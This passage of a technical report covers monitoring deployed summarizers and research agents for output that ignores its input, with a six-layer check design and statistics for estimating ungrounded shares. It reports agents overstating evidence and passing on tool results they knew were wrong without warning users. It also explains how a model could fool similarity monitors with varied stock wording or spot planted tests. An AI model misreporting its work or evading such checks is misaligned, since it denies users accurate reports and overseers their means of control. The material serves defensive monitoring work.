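The 60% in the example may be optimistic. A third of Whisper's hallucinations never recurred, even though the recordings contained no speech that could make them differ. A summarizer often has more to work with, because it may have the name of a file it failed to open. The name "Bergen salmon supply" could lead it to invent delivery temperatures and a clause on Norwegian law, while "Leeds office lease" could lead to rent reviews and English law. The two summaries would share almost nothing, even though neither drew on its contract. Mirages can vary in the same way because the model adapts its description to the question.

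Partly grounded text is another common source of misses. In the annotated test, the model translated a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm as a statement that a hotel was in central Stockholm, near the train station, keeping only the city from the original. The check for repeats flagged only one of the 90 hallucinations of this kind. An operator could compare individual sentences instead of whole summaries, which would reveal a stock liability clause in an otherwise specific summary. But this would also cause more false alarms, because grounded summaries share many sentences too.

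An output can also be specific to its sources and still misrepresent them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long, cited reports. They call a claim smoothed if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For example, one report stated that a type of image-recognition model needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting (learning accidental details of its training data). The evidence showed advantages only in particular comparisons, and such models can overfit more when training data is scarce.

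A language model first extracted each report's main conclusions so that they could be checked for smoothing. One agent then searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for limits and contrary evidence. A judge model compared each conclusion with everything both agents found and scored its smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially misleading.

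Across seven systems and four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that scored at least 3 ranged from 23% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 93% (Gemini Deep Research). The true rates may be lower, because in a sample of 73 claims, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. Two annotators gave the same score 58% of the time, so people also find smoothing hard to judge.

This was partly because the agents had barely read their sources. On one set of 65 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which often leave out the qualifications in the full text. Singha Roy and colleagues then had both agents rewrite their reports under different conditions. For 61 of the questions, the table shows the share of conclusions that scored at least 3.

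| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and the same instructions | 12% | 25% |

When the agent had both the full text and the instructions in its context, smoothing fell by more than half, so the smoothed claims depended partly on what the agent could see. A search for repeated outputs would probably miss these claims, because reports on different questions reach different conclusions. A search for stock phrases might catch a few, since smoothed claims share some language, such as "definitively proves" and "the best approach". Singha Roy and colleagues did not compare the reports with each other, so it is unknown whether smoothing makes them more alike.

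### Evidence that would settle the dispute

No study described here gives both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for the summarizers and agents that people use now. The annotated translations come from a small model. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* acknowledges that the translators who labeled them could tell that a translation was detached from its source, but not whether the model had produced it without using the source.

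Researchers could settle much of the dispute by collecting outputs from current models and establishing how each model used its input. They could give the models many real contracts, some on standard forms and some with unusual terms, and secretly withhold all or half of the text in some runs. They would then know what each model received. To find out whether a model used a contract it received, they could change individual terms and run the model several times on each version. They would also need to choose the outputs at random, because a sample picked by existing detectors leaves out whatever those detectors miss.

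About 2,000 grounded summaries from a batch of realistic size would be enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. A near-duplicate rate of 5% would produce about 100 false matches, and a rate of 0.5% about ten. If the example's other assumptions hold, that difference is large enough to distinguish a check whose flags are right 11% of the time from one whose flags are right 55% of the time. Measuring the misses would take a few hundred ungrounded summaries, including some for which the model had a file name or a detailed question to build on.

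## Monitoring a deployed pipeline without reference answers

Until someone runs that experiment, operators have to choose checks for live traffic, which has no reference summaries. Most already watch for errors, slow responses and outages. A summarizer that receives a blank contract and writes a stock summary passes all of these checks, because the summary arrives on time and in the right format.

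### Failures that set off no alarm

For *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 public incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, company reports and the press. Bajaj classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Half of the 36 incidents took 72 hours or more to detect. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, because a crashed server produces the errors that ordinary monitoring counts.

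The 53% is a rough figure. Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second engineer checked 20 incidents and agreed on the type of failure every time, but did not check which ones were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation systems, which count as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also overrepresent severe incidents that reached a court or a regulator, and they leave out any failure that nobody noticed.

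Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that go unnoticed only because nobody has set up the right check. An operator can usually detect a summary that ignores the contract, since they have both documents and only need to compare them.

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) describes having a second model grade outputs as the usual practice, but the cost grows with traffic, so operators grade only a small portion of outputs. General grades can also miss ungrounded outputs, since *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that a constant reply unrelated to the request can score very well with automatic judges. A judge is more useful here if it is asked a narrower question, such as which of ten contracts a summary describes.

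### A design in six layers

There is no standard procedure for this kind of monitoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, the US standards agency. They concluded that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are "nascent" and that practitioners lack trusted guidelines. The following design draws on separate studies of translation, radiology, contracts and agents, but has not been published or validated as a system.

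| Layer | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record input length and hash | Access to the pipeline; works on a single item; no model calls | Blank, shortened or duplicated inputs | A complete contract that the model ignores |
| Strip fixed text | A list of headings, disclaimers and names; no model calls | Nothing alone, but it makes the later comparisons fairer | Stock phrases that are not on the list |
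| Compare output similarity with source similarity | Dozens of outputs, preferably hundreds; the original files; no calls to the summarizer | Stock text that repeats across different contracts | Stock text that varies |
| Retrieval test on a sample | About 50 summaries for a rough estimate; one judge call each, or access to word probabilities | Summaries with no trace of their contract, however varied | Rare failures, and stock text with one identifying detail |
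| Planted test inputs | About 30 of each kind; one full run per input | Summaries of blank files; ignored clauses | Faults that affect only certain customers' files |
| Check the logs of flagged items | Stored logs, including those of subagents; staff time | The point at which the text went missing | Text that arrived but had no effect |

The operator should record the length and hash of each text at the last step before the model, after the file reader and any automatic shortening. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical texts have the same hash, and different texts almost always have different ones. If a 40-page contract arrives as 300 characters, the file reader has probably failed. If twenty contracts arrive with the same hash, the model may have received the same error page twenty times.

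Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a system that filled gaps with cached or default values when a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out. Its logs showed no failures. Simple rules can catch some of these faults. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, describes a monitor for data tables that looks for sudden changes in the number of rows or missing values, without making any model calls. It is meant to catch silent faults such as a filter that drops 95% of the rows. A similar check for contracts would compare the length of the extracted text with the file's page count.

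Before comparing summaries, a program should remove the required headings and disclaimers, and mask party names and anything else in the file name. Prices, notice periods and liability caps should stay, since they distinguish one contract from another.

The program can then measure, for each pair of contracts, how similar the sources are and how similar the summaries are:

excess(i, j) = s(Y_i, Y_j) − E[s(Y_i, Y_j) | s(X_i, X_j)]

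Here s is a similarity score from 0 to 1, X_i and X_j are the contracts, and Y_i and Y_j are their summaries. The second term is the average similarity between summaries of equally similar contracts in earlier, grounded batches. Suppose two summaries score 0.92. If their contracts score 0.95 and summaries of such pairs average 0.90, the excess is 0.02. If the contracts score 0.40 and summaries of such pairs average 0.55, the excess is 0.37, and someone should review the pair.

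This comparison has to use the original files, not the text the model received. If the model received eight blank pages, its inputs would be identical, so eight identical summaries would look justified. It also helps to compare only the clauses a summary should cover, because two contracts can share 90% of their text and still differ on every term that matters to the lawyer.

For the retrieval test, the judge receives a stripped summary and ten stripped contracts of the same type, and picks the contract the summary describes. If the service provides word probabilities, the operator can instead score each of 50 summaries under ten contracts, which takes 500 calculations. Wang and colleagues also suggest a looser version that counts a success if the true source is among the top few candidates. This helps when contracts come in nearly identical pairs, although accepting the top two of ten doubles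 the chance level to 20%.

Planted inputs should enter through the same upload route as customers' files, and the operator must keep the results from reaching customers. A blank contract should produce a refusal, and a contract with an edited notice period should produce a summary with the new period. If one contract's text arrives under another's file name, the summary should match the text. If the system declines 30 out of 30 blank files, its failure rate on them is probably below 10%, because a system that failed 10% of the time would decline all 30 only about 4% of the time. Rao and colleagues point out that some models can detect when they are being tested. Blank pages always look odd, so swapped and edited contracts are less likely to be recognized as tests.

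An operator can use logs to tell whether the contract behind a flagged summary was missing or ignored, but the logs may contain private information. The operator could keep the length and hash of every input for a long time and delete the full text after a few weeks. One participant in the NIST workshops was unsure what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly, so operators should decide on a response beforehand. If contracts arrived blank, the operator should hold the summaries and rerun them after the repair. If the contracts arrived but had no effect, the prompt or the model needs to change. If the contracts really were alike, nothing needs fixing.

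For a pipeline that writes 1,000 summaries a day, 50 judge calls and ten planted inputs would add 60 model calls, compared with 5,000 for sampling every contract five more times. However, the judge calls are longer than ordinary ones because each includes ten contracts.

### Comparing like with like

Human summaries are a poor baseline for the expected similarity between outputs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that models' summaries are systematically less varied than people's in words, sentence structure and organization, so even a model that uses its input properly would look suspicious.

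A single model's outputs also vary with the kind of input. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, built a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. The first version compared every response with one set of overall statistics. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 in early tests, but on realistically varied inputs it wrongly flagged 92% of harmless responses. When Yin compared each response only with the baseline for its own prompt, the false-positive rate fell to 30%, and the detector still caught every strong attack.

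This was a small case study and did not involve summaries, but the same problem is likely with contracts. Summaries of leases resemble each other more than they resemble summaries of loans, so a single threshold for both would flag too many leases. The operator needs a separate baseline for each contract type and language, and a new one whenever the prompt or model changes. The model may change without notice. In March 2023, developers noticed that GPT-4 was behaving differently although OpenAI had announced no update, and Bajaj estimates that they took about a week to detect the change. Rerunning a small fixed set of contracts every few days would show whether the baseline had moved.

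Even a 30% false-positive rate would flag 300 of every 1,000 grounded summaries, so the operator would have to watch the daily count of flags instead of reading every flagged summary. The operator also has to confirm that the baseline batch was grounded, for instance by editing some of its contracts and rerunning the pipeline on them.

### Estimating the ungrounded share

A retrieval test can also estimate how many summaries are ungrounded. Suppose the judge chooses among ten contracts and is right 95% of the time when the summaries are grounded. For summaries with no trace of their contract, it should be right 10% of the time by luck. If u is the ungrounded share, the expected match rate m is:

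m = 0.95(1 − u) + 0.10u

Rearranging this gives:

u = (0.95 − m) / (0.95 − 0.10)

If the judge matches 39 of 50 sampled summaries, m is 0.78 and u is 0.17/0.85, or 20%. The 95% interval for the match rate is 0.78 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 50), or about 0.67 to 0.89, so the ungrounded share is roughly 6% to 34%. The operator can be fairly sure that something is wrong, but not how serious it is. Estimating the ungrounded share to within five points either way would take about 370 summaries.

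*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction to estimate how often a model's answers are right when the judge makes mistakes. Its interval also allows for uncertainty about the judge. If the operator had based the 95% on 40 summaries known to be grounded and the 10% on 40 known to be ungrounded, the method would give an interval of about 4% to 36%.

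The estimate applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which summaries are ungrounded. Of the 11 that the judge failed to match, about nine would be ungrounded and two would be grounded summaries that it got wrong. One of the 39 matched summaries would also be ungrounded.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found a similar gap between batches and single items. They trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was right from the model's uncertainty about each word, using only the 20 most probable words at each step. After training on two science and mathematics benchmarks, the classifier estimated nine models' accuracy on eight other benchmarks with average errors of 3 to 15 percentage points. These estimates could be close even when the classifier was almost useless for single answers, because its errors tended to cancel out. In a test on chat conversations, it tracked a judge's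 scores well for only four of the nine models. The classifier is also a poor test of whether a model ignored its input, since a model can assign very high probability to stock text.

The 95% healthy accuracy has to be measured on the same kind of contract as the sample. If all 50 contracts follow one standard form, good summaries may be hard to tell apart. With a healthy accuracy of 80%, the same 39 matches would give an ungrounded share of 0.02/0.70, or about 3% instead of 20%.

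Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the material. Fiedler measured accuracy with Youden's J (true-positive rate plus true-negative rate, minus 1), the score Robertson and Koyejo used for their judge. When Mistral Large graded two models' answers, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other in mathematics, but 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. Using one model's figures to correct another's scores could make the worse model look better.

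In the contract example, J is 0.95 − 0.10, or 0.85. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error. If healthy accuracy were 40%, J would be 0.30, and with the same ungrounded share and sample size the interval would extend about 44 points either way. Choosing contracts that the judge can tell apart would narrow it more than collecting more summaries would.

Small samples also can't detect rare failures. Bajaj proposes a limit of 20 failures per 1,000 requests for internal document summarization, weighted by severity. An operator would have to test roughly 800 summaries to distinguish an ungrounded share of 2% from zero.

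### Agents and small batches

An agent that reviews a folder may produce only one final report, which leaves the operator nothing to compare. But if it sends a subagent to read each of 100 files, the subagents write 100 reports under nearly the same instructions. The operator should compare these reports directly, because the main agent may combine 40 identical ones into a single varied text.

The main agent can't be relied on to flag a subagent's false claims. Yang and colleagues found that agents often repeat them. Some agents questioned a tool's result in their written reasoning, and even gave the correct answer there, but still passed on the wrong one and rarely warned the user. Agents also often made more tool calls when the results were false, so repeated calls about one file are a reason to check its log. A lack of repeated calls doesn't show that the results are correct, because agents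 that receive truncated data rarely try again.

Short reports need a different baseline. If 90 of 100 files contain no defects, 90 reports of "no issues found" may be correct. The operator can require each report to quote a line that occurs only in its own file, and have a program search the file for it. This proves only that the subagent received the line, not that it reviewed the rest. Requiring a one-sentence description of each file would also make the retrieval test usable on short reports, provided that neutral labels replace the file names so the subagent can't guess the contents. The operator should also record the length and hash of each tool result separately. Pandey suggests classifying results as successful, partial or failed, and watching for a rise in partial ones.

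With only eight contracts, the operator can take the wrong candidates from an archive so that the judge still chooses among ten. If healthy accuracy is 95%, eight grounded summaries would produce three or more failures less than 1% of the time, so that result would justify an alarm. The test would almost certainly raise an alarm if all eight contracts arrived blank, but would do so only about 22% of the time if two of the eight summaries were ungrounded. For a small, important batch, it makes more sense to edit a key clause in every contract and rerun all eight, or to have someone read them.

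### Use in production

Pandey describes the case closest to live use, a recommendation system that kept showing people very similar items while its accuracy scores remained good. Staff confirmed the problem one to two weeks later, when they measured the variety of its output. Pandey gives no figures from the system, and repetitive recommendations are not the same as ignored inputs. None of these studies documents a live summarization or agent pipeline that compares outputs across inputs to find ungrounded text, although companies may do this without publishing it.

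Pandey also simulated a collapse. In each of five weeks, a program generated 100 outputs, at first from 20 categories, then from eight, and finally from three. The ratio of categories to outputs fell from 0.20 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. Pandey set those accuracy figures in advance, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

The simulation also shows how a poor choice of measure can hide a collapse. Pandey's entropy score fell only from 0.965 to 0.867, apparently because it divides the entropy by the maximum possible for the categories still in use. In the fourth week, when eight categories were left, the score was slightly higher than at the start. Dividing by the maximum for the original 20 categories would have given a final score of about 0.32. An operator who tracks the variety of summaries should likewise use a fixed scale.

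### Training on the warning signal

Training the summarizer to reduce measured sameness could remove the warning without fixing the problem. A model can make its outputs more varied by using the contracts or by choosing its wording at random, and random wording is much easier to learn. A summarizer that always wrote one stock text could learn to choose among a thousand, and a search for repeats in a small batch would then find very few.

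The reward for varied output in agent training, described earlier, carries a similar risk. Wang and colleagues warn that it can keep a model's reasoning varied while the reasoning's dependence on the input falls towards zero. They did not train a model with a reward for making outputs differ between inputs, so the effect of such a reward is a prediction.

Retrieval accuracy would be a better target, because random variety doesn't help a judge find the right contract. But a model could still score well with stock text and one copied detail, such as a name. If the operator masked the names, the model might copy an unusual address or a clause number instead.

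The same thing can happen without any training. If engineers try twenty prompts and keep the one with the lowest similarity score, they may choose a prompt that only makes the wording more varied. An instruction such as "avoid repetitive phrasing" could improve the score even if the file reader is still returning blank pages.

It is safer to reward the model for correctly summarizing edited contracts. If the notice period is thirty days in one copy and ninety in another, the model can earn the full reward only by getting it from the text. The edits have to cover many different terms, or the model may learn to read only the clauses that developers usually change. The operator should also keep the similarity scores, the retrieval scores and some planted contracts out of training and prompt selection, so that these checks can still reveal a summarizer that has learned to pass the others.
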